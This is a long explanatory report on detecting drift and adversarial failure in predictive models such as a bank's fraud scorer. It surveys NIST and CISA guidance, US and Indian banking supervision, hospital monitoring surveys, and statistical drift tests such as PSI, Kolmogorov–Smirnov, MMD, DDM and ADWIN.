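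The remaining five controls are mostly adaptations of familiar practices. For SI-03(08), for instance, NIST suggests checking inputs for system commands, much as security tools check for SQL injection. This check is better suited to text than to the amounts and merchant codes that the fraud model takes as input.

### Drift as a side effect of change

Among the eleven examples, NIST mentions drift only under CM-04, as one possible result of an organisation's own configuration changes. In the gift-card case, the criminals changed their behaviour without any change at the bank, so nobody there would have had a reason to start an impact analysis.

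NIST probably omits drift because its method begins with a taxonomy of attacks, from which Vassilev and colleagues excluded failures that have no adversary. A control can still help with drift, but starting from attacks gives NIST no reason to look for one that does.

SA-15(01), quality metrics, comes close to covering drift. NIST recommends periodically reviewing the model against the organisation's own metrics and doesn't expect organisations to deploy a model that fails them. If the bank chose "share of fraud among approved purchases" as a metric and reviewed it monthly with fresh labels, it would have a drift monitor. But the metrics NIST describes concern the reliability of the training data and algorithms and resistance to known attacks. NIST also assigns the control to the training and deployment phases, but not to maintenance. Drift monitoring would also fit under CA-07, continuous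 monitoring, but that is one of the 48 controls that NIST has listed without elaborating on them.

An organisation that followed all eleven examples exactly could still miss the gift-card fraud, but it could catch the fraud by adding one metric to a process it already runs. The argument for extending existing controls is most convincing here, though the organisation has to know which metric to add.

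### The Cyber AI Profile

NIST has a second, higher-level project. Its Cybersecurity Framework is a voluntary list of 106 outcomes that a security programme should achieve, grouped under six functions: govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. An outcome might be that someone monitors networks for harmful events. SP 800-53 is one source of controls for achieving these outcomes.

*Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025), a preliminary NIST draft, describes what AI changes about each of the framework's outcomes in three areas: securing AI systems, using AI for defence, and resisting attackers who use AI. It gives each outcome a proposed priority from 1 (most urgent) to 3. Like the overlay, it assumes that the organisation already has a cybersecurity programme. Where it identifies nothing specific to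 AI, it states that "standard cybersecurity practices apply", meaning that the existing programme is sufficient.

That phrase appears often enough to make the draft look like an argument for the extension view. Its guidance on securing AI systems covers monitoring the physical environment, combining information from several sources, and estimating the impact and scope of a harmful event. The last of these seems optimistic. When a thief steals a file, investigators can estimate the damage from access logs. But if the bank's model has been approving fraudulent gift-card purchases, they can't tell from access logs which of 20,000 daily purchases were fraudulent.

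Megas and colleagues do add guidance on adversarial inputs. One outcome covers monitoring hardware, software, their data and runtime environments. They give it top priority for securing AI systems and propose that organisations monitor model inputs and outputs for adversarial inputs and odd behaviour. Under another outcome, analysts examine adversarial inputs to understand what the attacker was doing. Megas and colleagues also recommend logging AI systems' network traffic separately, so that investigators can tell whether a person or an AI system started an event.

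Megas and colleagues are less encouraging about resilience. An organisation can usually recover from a bad software update by restoring the previous version, but restoring an earlier version of a model may not remove a weakness to certain inputs, because the earlier version may have it too. Megas and colleagues warn that a resistant replacement may be difficult to build and deploy. They also describe AI systems as harder to predict and diagnose than other computer systems, with some vulnerabilities inherent in the model or its training data.

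They bring up drift when discussing the use of AI for defence, where they recommend human checks and confidence thresholds to protect AI security tools against manipulation, drift and false outputs. A confidence threshold marks whether an output is reliable enough to act on. It helps when a model assigns low confidence to its answer, which the bank's model never did with the gift cards. Human checks could catch the fraud, but only if staff reviewed some of the payments that the model classified as safe.

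NIST discussed the draft at the same January 2026 workshop. According to NIST's account, participants supported the Profile but asked the agency not to make its guidelines too specific, because technology changes quickly. They also wanted implementation resources, especially for smaller organisations, and said that testing AI systems was a common difficulty. These requests conflict, because a guideline vague enough to last ten years will not give a small lender enough detail to test a fraud model. *Workshop Summary Report for "Cyber AI Profile" Hybrid Workshop* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2026) lists both the Profile's stability over time and ideas for specific, risk-based guidance among the main themes.

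### Drift as a data-security risk

In May 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI and agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published joint guidance, *AI Data Security*. They divided the risks into three areas: the data supply chain, maliciously modified data and data drift.

Listing drift as a security risk changes how a company handles it. A data science team may regard falling accuracy as routine and schedule retraining for next quarter. A security team that treats it as a risk has a reason to ask whether somebody caused it. Poisoning and drift can look alike from outside, since in both cases the model gets worse after the data change. Listing drift also makes someone responsible for it in companies where nobody was before.

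The agencies' general recommendations mostly protect the data, through checks on where they came from, digital signatures, encryption and access controls. These measures address poisoning and tampering but do little for drift, because drifted data are genuine. A digital signature on the bank's payment records would confirm that they match what the gateway sent, including the records of fraudulent purchases. For drift, the agencies recommend monitoring a system's inputs and outputs and retraining it on new data, though in the gift-card case the bank would also have needed labels.

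### A duty without a detector

Critics of this approach can object that an organisation learns from an overlay what to detect but not how to detect it. For example, under SI-04(02), automated methods should identify evasion, but the draft does not specify which methods work, how often they miss an attack, or how many false alarms they raise.

Stefan Axelsson showed in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) that when attacks are rare, even a low false-alarm rate can produce far more false alarms than real ones. Suppose that 20 of the bank's million daily payments are evasion attempts, and that a detector catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of the other payments. It would raise about 1,018 alarms a day, of which 18, or about one in 57, would be genuine. NIST lets the organisation set its own alert thresholds, so the bank could choose a stricter one to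 reduce false alarms, but it would then miss more attacks.

Defenders of the overlays can reply that SP 800-53 has always set requirements without naming the tools to meet them. It requires protection against malicious code without naming an antivirus product, and automated analysis of events without naming a SIEM. A standard that named products would go out of date quickly, and the workshop participants asked for less such detail. A requirement also has some value before a good tool exists, because an auditor can ask the bank how it detects evasion, and the bank must either show some method or record that it has accepted the risk.

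The reply works well for least privilege, configuration records and impact analysis, because organisations know how to do these things and the overlay only requires them to include the model. It works less well for SI-04(02). Companies could already buy antivirus software when NIST required protection against malicious code, but if no reliable detector of evasion exists for a given kind of model, organisations cannot reliably meet the requirement. Experiments are needed to determine how good the available tools are, which cannot be learned from the text of a control.

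A company could also assume that having a documented process means it is protected. According to Mondaq's *NIST Releases Draft Framework For AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment*, the Cyber AI Profile is voluntary and does not replace existing frameworks, but regulators and plaintiffs may come to use it as a benchmark for diligence. A company would then have good legal reasons to show that it has a process for adversarial inputs, whether or not the process catches any.

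NIST has since conceded part of the objection. In the report on its May 2026 workshop on incident response, which MeriTalk quotes, the agency warns that traditional response procedures "may fracture or be incomplete" when organisations apply them to AI. It still plans to extend its existing guidance by updating its incident-response guide, and it is considering additions to its log-management guidance to cover events in a model's life cycle and evidence for investigators. A log of predictions would be useful even without a good detector, because investigators could consult it once the chargebacks arrived.

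### The state of the drafts

On 20 October 2026, NIST renamed the overlay project, changing its abbreviation from COSAiS to COSIS. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* attributes the change to an executive order of 29 September, which tells federal departments and agencies to use "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI". NIST has not altered the documents it had already issued, so the January outline keeps its old title. Federal usage now counts fraud models and CV screeners as "super intelligence systems", but the new name does not affect the controls.

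NIST's drafts are late. It first hoped to publish one for comment early in the fiscal year that began in October 2025. In January 2026 it moved the target to the quarter ending in June, for two documents: NISTIR 8605, on the overlays in general, and NISTIR 8605A, on predictive AI. In early December 2026 the project page had no announcement of either draft and still offered only the January outline. Volumes on generative AI, AI developers and agents are to follow, and NIST planned to finish the series in 2027 if it had the resources.

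The Profile, now called the Cyber SI Profile, is also unfinished. NIST received more than 1,400 comments on the preliminary draft and held three online working sessions in April and May 2026. In mid-November, NIST's *Cyber SI Profile* page still listed the project's status as "Reviewing Comments".

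## The case that model monitoring is an old practice, and how common it is

Banks relied on statistical models long before AI security became a concern. HNC Software's Falcon system was screening two-thirds of the world's credit card transactions by the 1990s, according to the Reserve Bank of India's *FREE-AI Committee Report* (2025). In 1997 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises US national banks, issued guidance for examining credit scoring models. In 2000 it added guidance on model risk that focused on validation, which means checking that a model works as intended.

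People who hold this third view can accept most of the first view's claims about firewalls, DLP and SIEMs. They argue that a bank's "existing systems" already include model monitoring because another department has been doing it all along. This argument works only if the old practice catches the failures in question and firms follow it.

### What US supervisors asked for in 2011

The Federal Reserve and OCC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), known to bankers by its letter number, SR 11-7, covers quantitative methods that turn data into numerical estimates, which includes fraud scoring. The agencies wrote that model risk arises mainly because a model contains errors or because a bank uses a sound model in conditions it was not built for, sometimes "inadvertently as market conditions or customer behavior changes". The quoted words describe drift, which CISA and its partners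 listed as a data-security risk fourteen years later.

The agencies divided validation into three parts. The first is a review of the model's design and the evidence behind it. The second is ongoing monitoring, which starts when the model goes into service. Staff check that the inputs are still accurate and complete, and that nobody can change the code without approval and a log entry. They also compare the model with a benchmark, such as a model from an industry consortium. A consortium model already trained on gift-card fraud at other banks might have scored the purchases in the earlier example higher, but if both models had been trained on the same old data, their scores would match and both would be wrong.

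Monitoring also covers overrides, cases where staff reverse the model's decision. Refused payments produce no chargebacks, and overrides partly fill that gap. If a cardholder phones and an employee releases the payment, the bank has a record of a probable mistake. According to the agencies, a high override rate is often a sign that a model needs revision.

The third part, outcomes analysis, compares predictions with what happened. The agencies' best-known example is value-at-risk, a forecast of how much a trading desk might lose. If a desk forecasts a daily loss that it should exceed on only 1% of days, it should exceed it two or three times in 250 trading days. If it does so ten times, either the model is wrong or the desk has had very bad luck. The chance of ten or more under a correct model is about one in 4,000, assuming that one day's result does not affect the next. The agencies also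 told banks to check whether these days cluster, since a model can have the right number of them and still underestimate losses in every crisis.

For models that predict outcomes years away, such as a default late in a mortgage, the agencies recommended early-warning measures that begin soon after launch and supplement the full comparison. When results fall consistently outside the bank's limits, the bank should adjust or rebuild the model, then test the old and new versions against the same outcomes before switching.

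People who neither built the model nor use it should generally validate it. The agencies reasoned that users rarely challenge a result that benefits them. A fraud department, for instance, has little reason to complain about a model that refuses too many payments. Validators therefore need technical competence, an incentive to find faults and enough influence to get them fixed. Risk-control staff should have the authority to restrict a model's use.

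This practice would have caught the gift-card fraud, but slowly. The labels begin to arrive after six weeks, and a monthly comparison of outcomes would show the jump by about the tenth week. By then there would have been nearly 27,000 extra fraudulent purchases. SR 11-7 also called for a review of every model at least once a year. A bank that did no monitoring beyond this minimum could let through about 139,000 extra fraudulent purchases.

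### The 2026 replacement

US regulators replaced SR 11-7 on 17 April 2026. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, keeps all three parts of validation but relaxes much of the surrounding guidance.

| | 2011 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Quantitative methods with numerical output | "Complex" quantitative methods, including machine learning, but not generative AI, AI agents or fixed rules |
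| Banks addressed | All that the agencies supervise, in proportion to their size and use of models | Mainly those with more than $30 billion in assets |
| Review | At least once a year | No fixed interval |
| Validators | Generally people who neither built nor use the model | Experts with enough independence to be objective |
| Status | Sets out "supervisory expectations" | Not enforceable, and no criticism for non-compliance alone |

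Supervisors may still act against a bank whose poor handling of models breaks the law or amounts to an unsafe practice. But the third view relies heavily on supervisors making banks monitor their models, and that pressure is now weaker, at least on paper.

The regulators left out generative AI and agents because these are "novel and rapidly evolving", so a bank must apply its own risk management to them. The guidance therefore covers the fraud model from the earlier sections but not a language model that summarises customers' dispute letters. The American Banker opinion article *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* complains that bankers must sort out many of the concerns about AI themselves. The complaint is fair, but the exclusion removed less than it might seem to, because SR 11-7 applied only to models with quantitative output and so arguably never covered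 a program that writes prose.

In the OCC bulletin that announced the change, *Model Risk Management* (2026), the regulators promised to ask soon for information on how banks use AI, including generative AI and agents. The request was still only planned in July, according to *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026), by the consultancy CRA.

### No attacker, and suppliers who keep their code

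Neither the 2011 text nor its successor mentions anyone deliberately trying to deceive a model. The closest thing in SR 11-7 is sensitivity analysis, in which validators change an input slightly and see how much the output changes. A large change may mean the model is unstable. This resembles a test for evasion but has a different purpose. A validator would probably approve of the lower score that the thief in the earlier example got for a smaller afternoon purchase, since cheap daytime purchases really are safer on average. The thief succeeded because the scoring was sensible and he could choose the inputs.

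Successful evasion would appear in outcomes analysis as a rise in missed fraud. The validators would conclude that the model had deteriorated and might recommend retraining, without anyone looking for an attacker. Outcomes analysis would not detect model extraction or membership inference, because these attacks leave the model's predictions as accurate as before.

The practice of monitoring models also covers those from outside suppliers, at least in written guidance. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and OCC told banks to demand test results from vendors and to monitor purchased models against the banks' own outcomes. They also expected banks to have a contingency plan in case a vendor withdrew its product. A bank can do most of this without seeing the code. To check a purchased credit score, for example, it needs only the scores and a list of the borrowers who defaulted.

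A language model that runs on the supplier's servers is harder to check in this way. The supplier can change it overnight, and a summary of a dispute letter has no later outcome, such as a default, to compare it with. Participants in NIST's monitoring workshops told Rao and colleagues that they struggled to keep up with vendors' rapid releases and to check new features before using them. Suppliers may also use AI inside a service that a bank buys for another purpose. The Reserve Bank of India found that outsourcing agreements in India do not yet explicitly cover the AI risks of this arrangement.

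### The dispute over who owns drift

SR 11-7 makes the "model owner", usually in a business unit, accountable for how a model performs. Many people who work with models conclude that drift is a quality problem for that owner and has nothing to do with security. They have good practical reasons, since drift may have no culprit for a security team to find, and the owner knows the business, receives the labels and can arrange retraining. A security analyst who learned that 2% of gift-card purchases were fraudulent would not know whether that was alarming or normal for December.

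The alarm goes off before anyone knows the cause. A rise in missed fraud could come from new customer habits, a broken data feed, a thief probing the model or poisoned training data. An owner who assumes the cause is drift will retrain the model, which may make matters worse if the cause is poisoning. The gift-card case is also hard to classify. It is drift, but criminals caused it, and the bank's investigators would want to know about them.

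Opponents of split ownership add that each team may leave the alarm to the other. Rao and colleagues quote a workshop participant who asked, "Where do I report model behavior vs traditional security vulnerabilities?" Others asked who was responsible for fixing an incident and who could act on a finding. These questions show confusion among people who work on monitoring, but not that any alarms went unread. Anthropic's slowness to connect users' complaints with its load-balancing change is a closer example, although it happened within one company that had built the model itself.

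Dividing the work is not necessarily a mistake. SR 11-7 divides it among owners, risk-control staff and internal auditors, and gives each a defined task, but it has no instruction to pass a suspicious change to the security team. A bank could reasonably leave drift with the owner and require the owner to alert security whenever the new errors make money for somebody. The owner of a fraud model would have to do this nearly every time, and the owner of a model that forecasts demand for cash at branches only rarely.

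### The Reserve Bank of India's survey

The documents from US regulators describe what banks should do. The Federal Reserve and OCC wrote in 2011 that many of these activities were already common in the industry, but they gave no figures. India's central bank has published some figures.

Between February and May 2025, the Reserve Bank of India surveyed 612 of the institutions it supervises, including banks, non-bank lenders and development finance institutions. Together they held close to 90% of the sector's assets. Only 127 of them, or 20.8%, were using or developing AI, and most of the rest were small lenders. The central bank asked these 127 about their safeguards. The right-hand column of the table shows the survey's percentages as approximate numbers of institutions.

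| Practice | Share | Institutions |
|---|---|---|
| Retrain models periodically | 37% | 47 |
| Check for bias and fairness, during development only | 35% | 44 |
| Keep a person involved in decisions | 28% | 36 |
| Monitor data drift or model drift | 21% | 27 |
| Keep audit logs | 18% | 23 |
| Use tools that explain a model's predictions | 15% | 19 |
| Monitor performance in real time | 14% | 18 |
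| Carry out regular audits | 14% | 18 |

These are regulated financial firms, the kind the third view describes as experienced, and about four in five did not report monitoring drift. That figure somewhat overstates the neglect, because the 127 include institutions that were still developing their AI and had nothing in service to monitor. Even if half of them were in that position, the 27 that monitored drift would be just over 40% of the rest. Many respondents also relied on simple rule-based programs that do not learn from data, and some may not have considered these subject to drift. The institutions reported the figures themselves, so the figures could also overstate how many monitored drift.

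At least 16% of the institutions, about 20 of them, retrained their models without monitoring drift. Retraining a fraud or credit model usually requires recent cases with known outcomes, and a bank could use the same cases to measure how far the old model's accuracy had fallen. Some of these institutions may have compared the old and new versions at each retraining and not counted that as monitoring. The others had probably done the harder work of collecting the cases but skipped the simple calculation of the old model's accuracy.

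Most institutions had no dedicated policy for training AI models. They relied on existing IT, cybersecurity and privacy policies to govern how they obtained, prepared, stored and protected training data. This does not show that they tried to monitor models with the same policies, though an institution without a dedicated policy for its training data seems unlikely to have a careful one for drift.

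The central bank's existing IT rules already require access controls, audit trails and vulnerability assessments. The committee thought that institutions could extend these duties to AI, and that the cybersecurity guidelines might cover poisoning and adversarial attacks "in a limited way". Yet only 18% of the institutions kept audit logs for their AI. Only about a quarter of respondents had a formal process for AI incidents or failures, so many of the others would have had no set procedure to follow if they detected drift.

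A second survey covered 76 institutions and technology companies, and central bank staff followed up with senior technology executives at 55 of them. These executives said they preferred simpler models partly because such models worked with their older systems and were easier to control and explain. Choosing simpler models is a reasonable way to cope with old IT, and it may also be why monitoring seemed less urgent.

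### American hospitals

American hospitals report much more monitoring than Indian lenders do. According to ASTP (2025), the technology policy office of the US health department, 71% of them used predictive AI in 2024, most often to predict the course of an inpatient's illness. The American Hospital Association's *4 Actions to Close Hospitals’ Predictive AI Gap* (2025) reports that 82% of the hospitals using predictive AI evaluated it for accuracy, 74% evaluated it for bias, and 79% monitored it after putting it into service.

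The 79% is not comparable with the 21% in India because it includes any evaluation or monitoring after introduction, so a single check could qualify, whereas the Indian question was specifically about drift. It also counts hospitals, not models, so a hospital that monitored its sepsis model but not its scheduling model would still be among the 79%. ASTP found that fewer hospitals evaluated or monitored all or most of their models.

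More hospitals may be evaluating their predictive models. A study of 2023 data found that 61% of hospitals with predictive models evaluated them for accuracy, according to MedTech Dive, a trade publication. That is 21 percentage points higher than the figure from a year earlier. Such a rise would be fast for a change in hospital procedure, and the two surveys may have asked about different kinds of evaluation.

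The hospital data are also relevant to the ownership dispute. Nearly three-quarters of hospitals held several groups or officials accountable for evaluating predictive AI, and a quarter named four or more, according to Healthcare Dive. The most common were committees, task forces and department heads. The survey counts the accountable parties but doesn't show whether they check each other's work or each assume another is doing the evaluation.

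### Why organisations do not monitor

Rao and colleagues looked for obstacles to monitoring in a more open-ended way. They began with 23 papers and drafted categories, with some help from three language models. In April and May 2025, NIST held three online workshops for 33 federal specialists, 26 invited outside experts and 157 members of its AI Consortium. Rao and colleagues give the total attendance as more than 250, although these figures add up to 216. They then extended the reading to 87 papers, and two reviewers sorted the participants' statements by theme.

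The method is good for finding reasons, but it cannot show how common each one is. NIST did not record the sessions, so the quotations come from notes. The participants were also interested enough in monitoring to attend a workshop on it, so firms that had never considered the subject were presumably absent.

Five groups of obstacles came up across every kind of monitoring. The first was a lack of trusted methods and standards. Participants did not know which measures to track, which commercial tools anyone had tested, or what to do after finding an anomaly. One said metrics were calculated differently for each use of AI, so the organisation could not build a common monitoring platform. Some also worried that monitoring would intrude on users' privacy.

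The second group concerned visibility. Companies often cannot see inside a supplier's model, and some do not know which AI services their employees use on personal devices. The third concerned the pace of change. Human reviewers cannot keep up when a system gains users and features quickly.

The last two were incentives and resources. Customers may not pay for monitoring, competition rewards a fast release, and a firm that reports an incident exposes itself. Monitoring takes computing power and skilled staff, and participants had trouble hiring such staff or training their existing employees. An organisation without experts may monitor the wrong things and become overconfident.

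Participants had difficulty telling when drift had made a model stale. They also wanted agreed baselines and thresholds. Setting a baseline is partly technical, but a person has to decide how much error the business will accept.

### How much of the gap is technical

For conventional predictive models, the evidence suggests that the obstacles to monitoring are mostly organisational. Supervisors described comparing predictions with outcomes in 2011, and the statistical methods were already old. IT departments routinely keep audit logs, yet fewer than one in five of the Indian institutions kept one for AI. If the main obstacle were technical difficulty, we would expect logs to be common and drift monitoring rare, but both were rare. More institutions retrained their models than measured whether the models needed retraining.

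Organisational problems can also be hard to fix. A small lender with one data scientist cannot have an independent validator, however clearly it assigns responsibilities. Late labels are also a technical limit, even for a perfectly organised bank.

Generative AI is harder to monitor. Rao and colleagues note that evaluators often have no reliable reference for deciding whether a language model's output is correct. Even if a bank appointed an owner, hired a validator and logged every summary of a dispute letter, its staff would still have to read a sample of the letters to estimate how many summaries were wrong.

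## Whether drift can be detected in time

An organisation that has appointed an owner for its model and hired a validator still has to notice drift before it causes more damage than the organisation can bear. It may have only days to do so for a fraud model, but a whole season for a model that forecasts demand for cash at branches. Detection methods differ mainly in the data they need. Many compare recent inputs with older ones and need no labels. Others count the model's errors, which requires labels, or try to estimate accuracy from the model's outputs alone.

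### Comparing recent inputs with older ones

Most drift monitors compare a reference window, such as the payments on which the bank trained its model, with a current window, such as yesterday's payments. To calculate the population stability index (PSI), an analyst first divides a feature into bins. If e is a bin's share of the reference window and a is its share of the current window, then

PSI = Σ (a − e) · ln(a/e)

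where the sum runs over all the bins. Suppose the bank sorts purchases by amount into four bins, each of which held 25% of the payments in the training data. Customers now spend more per purchase, and the shares are 15, 20, 30 and 35%.

| Purchase amount | e | a | a − e | ln(a/e) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 0.25 | 0.15 | −0.10 | −0.511 | 0.0511 |
| Lower middle | 0.25 | 0.20 | −0.05 | −0.223 | 0.0112 |
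| Upper middle | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.182 | 0.0091 |
| Highest | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.10 | 0.336 | 0.0336 |

The products add up to about 0.105. Rises and falls can't cancel out, because a − e and ln(a/e) always have the same sign.

By convention, a PSI below 0.10 needs no action, a value from 0.10 to 0.25 calls for investigation, and anything higher may mean rebuilding the model. The bank's 0.105 would be just high enough to investigate. Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues (2023), in *The Population Resemblance Statistic*, trace these thresholds to a 1994 book by the credit-scoring specialist Edward Lewis and call them arbitrary. Lewis did not tie them to a defined size of change or to the number of cases, even though a small sample can differ considerably from the reference by chance.

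When nothing has changed, n × PSI approximately follows a chi-square distribution with B − 1 degrees of freedom, where n is the number of cases and B is the number of bins. PSI therefore averages about (B − 1)/n. With 50 cases and ten bins, that average is 0.18, well inside the range for investigation even though nothing has changed. In simulations with these numbers, Potgieter and colleagues found that PSI reached 0.25 in 23.6% of trials. In the bank's four-bin example, chance alone pushes n × PSI above 7.81 only 5% of the time. A PSI of 0.105 gives an n × PSI of 5.25 if it comes from 50 payments, which could easily be chance, and 105 if it comes from 1,000 payments, which could not.

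Potgieter and colleagues also say the thresholds miss real changes in large samples. When they simulated a true shift of 0.1 with 500 cases, PSI almost never reached 0.25. This criticism seems less fair, since on Lewis's own scale a shift of 0.1 is barely worth investigating.

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares cumulative shares. In the example, the lowest bin held 25% of the reference payments, the lowest two held 50% and the lowest three 75%. The current figures are 15, 35 and 65%, so the largest gap is 15 percentage points, and the test gives the probability that chance alone would produce a gap at least that large. With enough data, almost any gap becomes statistically significant. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical lender whose customers were 50% male when it built its model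 and are 50.5% male in a later sample of 100,000. The p-value is 0.15%, so an analyst who relied on the test would report a change too small to matter to the lender.

Both groups of statisticians prefer to decide first how much change is tolerable. Potgieter and colleagues test whether any bin's share has moved by more than a chosen amount, such as five percentage points, and derive the alarm threshold from the sample size. Du Pisanie and colleagues suggest adding up the smaller of the two shares in each bin. For the bank, this "overlap" is 0.85, which a manager can read as 15% of payments having moved to other bins.

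PSI and the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test usually check one feature at a time. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares all the features together. The analyst chooses a function k that gives a number near 1 for two similar payments and near 0 for two very different ones, and then calculates

MMD² = (average k within the reference window) + (average k within the current window) − 2 · (average k between the windows)

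If both windows come from the same distribution, payments in different windows resemble each other about as much as payments in the same window do, and the result is close to 0. To see how large a result chance could produce, the analyst shuffles the payments between the windows many times and recalculates each time. MMD can detect that large purchases have moved from day to night and small ones from night to day, even if amounts and hours look normal separately.

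Whether drift is detected depends heavily on the choice of test. Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, shifted people's ages by up to 20 years in a standard dataset on incomes. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) with its default settings detected almost none of this drift, while the simpler Kolmogorov–Smirnov test raised an alarm on up to 90% of the days with drift.

### Concept drift that leaves the inputs unchanged

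No improvement to these input monitors would let them detect pure concept drift. Suppose that each fraudulent gift-card purchase replaces a legitimate one with the same amount, shop, hour and so on, so that P(y|x) rises twentyfold while P(x) stays the same. An input monitor calculates a number D from the day's payments x and raises an alarm if D exceeds a limit, so the probability of an alarm depends only on P(x). An alarm is therefore as likely on a day with 20 frauds as on a day with 400.

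The argument applies to PSI, MMD and any future test, however much data is available. It also applies to monitoring the model's scores, which stayed flat in the gift-card case.

In the original gift-card case, the criminals added 380 purchases a day, which changed the inputs slightly. If the bank sorts payments into gift cards and everything else, the PSI is 0.000007, about 1/14,000 of Lewis's lower threshold. A significance test on a million payments might detect the increase, which is 2.7 standard deviations, but it would also detect changes caused by paydays and bank holidays.

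*Developing medical imaging AI for emerging infectious diseases* gives the example of a model for predicting COVID-19 deaths that was trained before vaccines were available. Once most patients were vaccinated, the model would have greatly overestimated their risk. If its inputs left out vaccination, two patients with identical inputs could have very different chances of dying.

### Counting errors as labels arrive

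A monitor that receives labels can follow the error rate itself. Two standard methods are now fairly old. João Gama and colleagues proposed the Drift Detection Method, or DDM, in *Learning with Drift Detection* (2004). After i labelled cases, let p be the share of errors so far, with standard error

s = √(p(1 − p)/i)

The program stores the values of p and s from when p + s was lowest, as p_min and s_min. It gives a warning when p + s reaches p_min + 2·s_min and reports drift at p_min + 3·s_min. From the warning onwards, it saves incoming cases so that engineers have recent data for retraining.

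Suppose the bank's model has got 5% of 10,000 labelled cases wrong, which puts the limit for drift at about 5.65%. The error rate then jumps to 7%. Because the 10,000 old cases still count towards p, the running figure climbs slowly and typically takes about 2,900 more labelled cases to reach the limit.

Albert Bifet and Ricard Gavaldà addressed this problem with ADWIN, short for adaptive windowing, in *Learning from Time-Changing Data with Adaptive Windowing* (2007). ADWIN keeps a window of recent results and tries dividing it at many points into an older part with n₀ cases and a newer part with n₁. In the simplest version, it discards the older part and reports a change if the two error rates differ by more than

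ε = √( ln(4/δ′) / (2m) ), where 1/m = 1/n₀ + 1/n₁

Here δ′ is a small number that limits false alarms, and it shrinks as the window grows. The window is long while the model is stable and short after a change, so old successes no longer hide new errors. The drawback is that the threshold has to be strict, because the program makes many comparisons.

Factories have long used a related method, the CUSUM chart. It adds up how far errors exceed their expected level and raises an alarm when the total passes a limit, so a small excess that persists can trigger the alarm just as a brief large one can. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* cites recent work that applies CUSUM charts to medical AI.

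Error-based detection takes time even when labels arrive quickly. *DriftGuard* (2026) covers demand forecasts in supply chains, where sales figures provide the correct answer. Its error-based detector found 92% of the drifts but needed 12 days to distinguish them from normal variation.

For many models, the labels needed to check accuracy arrive long after the predictions. As du Pisanie and colleagues point out, a lender that expects five of 100 new customers to default within a year can check this only when the year is over, and banks monitor the inputs in the meantime. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems*, a 2025 review of 136 studies by Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, also describes using drift in the inputs or predictions as a stand-in for accuracy.

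### The price of labels

The number of labels needed depends on how small a decline the bank wants to notice. To detect a rise in the error rate from p₀ to p₁ with a one-sided test at the 5% level and 80% power, it needs about

n = [ (1.645·√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842·√(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀) ]²

labelled cases. The 1.645 keeps the chance of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.842 gives an 80% chance of noticing a real rise. For a rise from 5% to 7%, n is about 820. For a rise from 5% to 6% it is about 3,100, because halving the difference roughly quadruples the sample. A bank that wanted the same assurance for ten groups of customers separately would need ten times as many labels.

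A large change is much easier to detect. Suppose the bank makes the 200 daily calls to gift-card buyers described earlier and raises an alarm whenever two or more of them report fraud. At the old fraud rate of one in a thousand, the alarm would go off by chance about once every 57 days. At the new rate of one in fifty, it would have a 91% chance of going off on any given day, if the cardholders answer the phone. The bank would probably learn of the fraud after about 380 extra fraudulent purchases instead of nearly 16,000.

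This works only because the bank makes all 200 of its daily calls to gift-card buyers. If it chose the 200 at random from all million payments, about four calls would go to gift-card buyers, and it would hear of a gift-card fraud about once every twelve days. Making 200 calls a day for each of 50 types of purchase would take 10,000 calls a day. Complaints, or a good guess by the fraud team, could help the bank decide which types to check.

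An input alarm could also do that when the inputs have changed. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) sets out a policy for when a detector reports drift but the organisation has too few labels to retrain safely. The system alerts staff and lowers its threshold for further warnings. It can retrain the model if enough labels arrive while the detector still reports drift. Most organisations could follow such a rule by hand, using the alarm as a reason to pay for labels.

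Labels can be wrong as well as late. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, a study of software that warns of sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection), identified cases using standard clinical criteria, which don't always agree with a doctor's review of the patient's record. If a hospital changed how it recorded sepsis, the model's measured error rate could change even if the model performed as before.

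### Estimating accuracy without labels

Engineers can estimate a model's accuracy from its probabilities if these are calibrated, so that about 30% of payments given a 0.3 probability of fraud are fraudulent. When the bank approves such a payment, it has a 0.3 chance of being wrong. Averaging these chances over a day's payments gives an estimated error rate. If more customers travel abroad and the model is less certain about foreign payments, the estimate rises weeks before the first chargeback.

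The estimate depends on the calibration still being correct, and concept drift makes the calibration wrong. For the gift cards, the estimate would stay at about 20 frauds a day while criminals were committing 400.

Another approach trains a second model to predict the first one's errors. In *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026) tried this with programs that look for disease in chest X-rays. Their error predictors explained only 6 to 8% of the variation in error between images. The researchers attribute this to their small training sample and do not consider it a fair test of the method. They also warn that such methods fail whenever a change affects the errors but not the signal used to estimate them, which is the bank's difficulty with gift cards.

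### False alarms

Suppose the bank's model uses 200 features and the bank tests each of them for drift every day at the 1% level. Even when nothing has changed, each test raises an alarm on 1% of days. The bank will get 200 × 0.01 = 2 false alarms a day on average, or 730 a year. If the features were independent, 87% of days would have at least one false alarm.

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests. Testing each feature at the 0.005% level would reduce false alarms to about one every hundred days, but the bank would miss smaller changes.

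Singh measured false alarms by drawing 30 daily batches from an unchanged dataset with 14 features. The PSI alarm threshold was 0.2, which Singh calls the industry standard, although Lewis's figures were 0.10 and 0.25.

| Cases per day | Days with a false PSI alarm, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| 50 | 30 |
| 100 | 29 |
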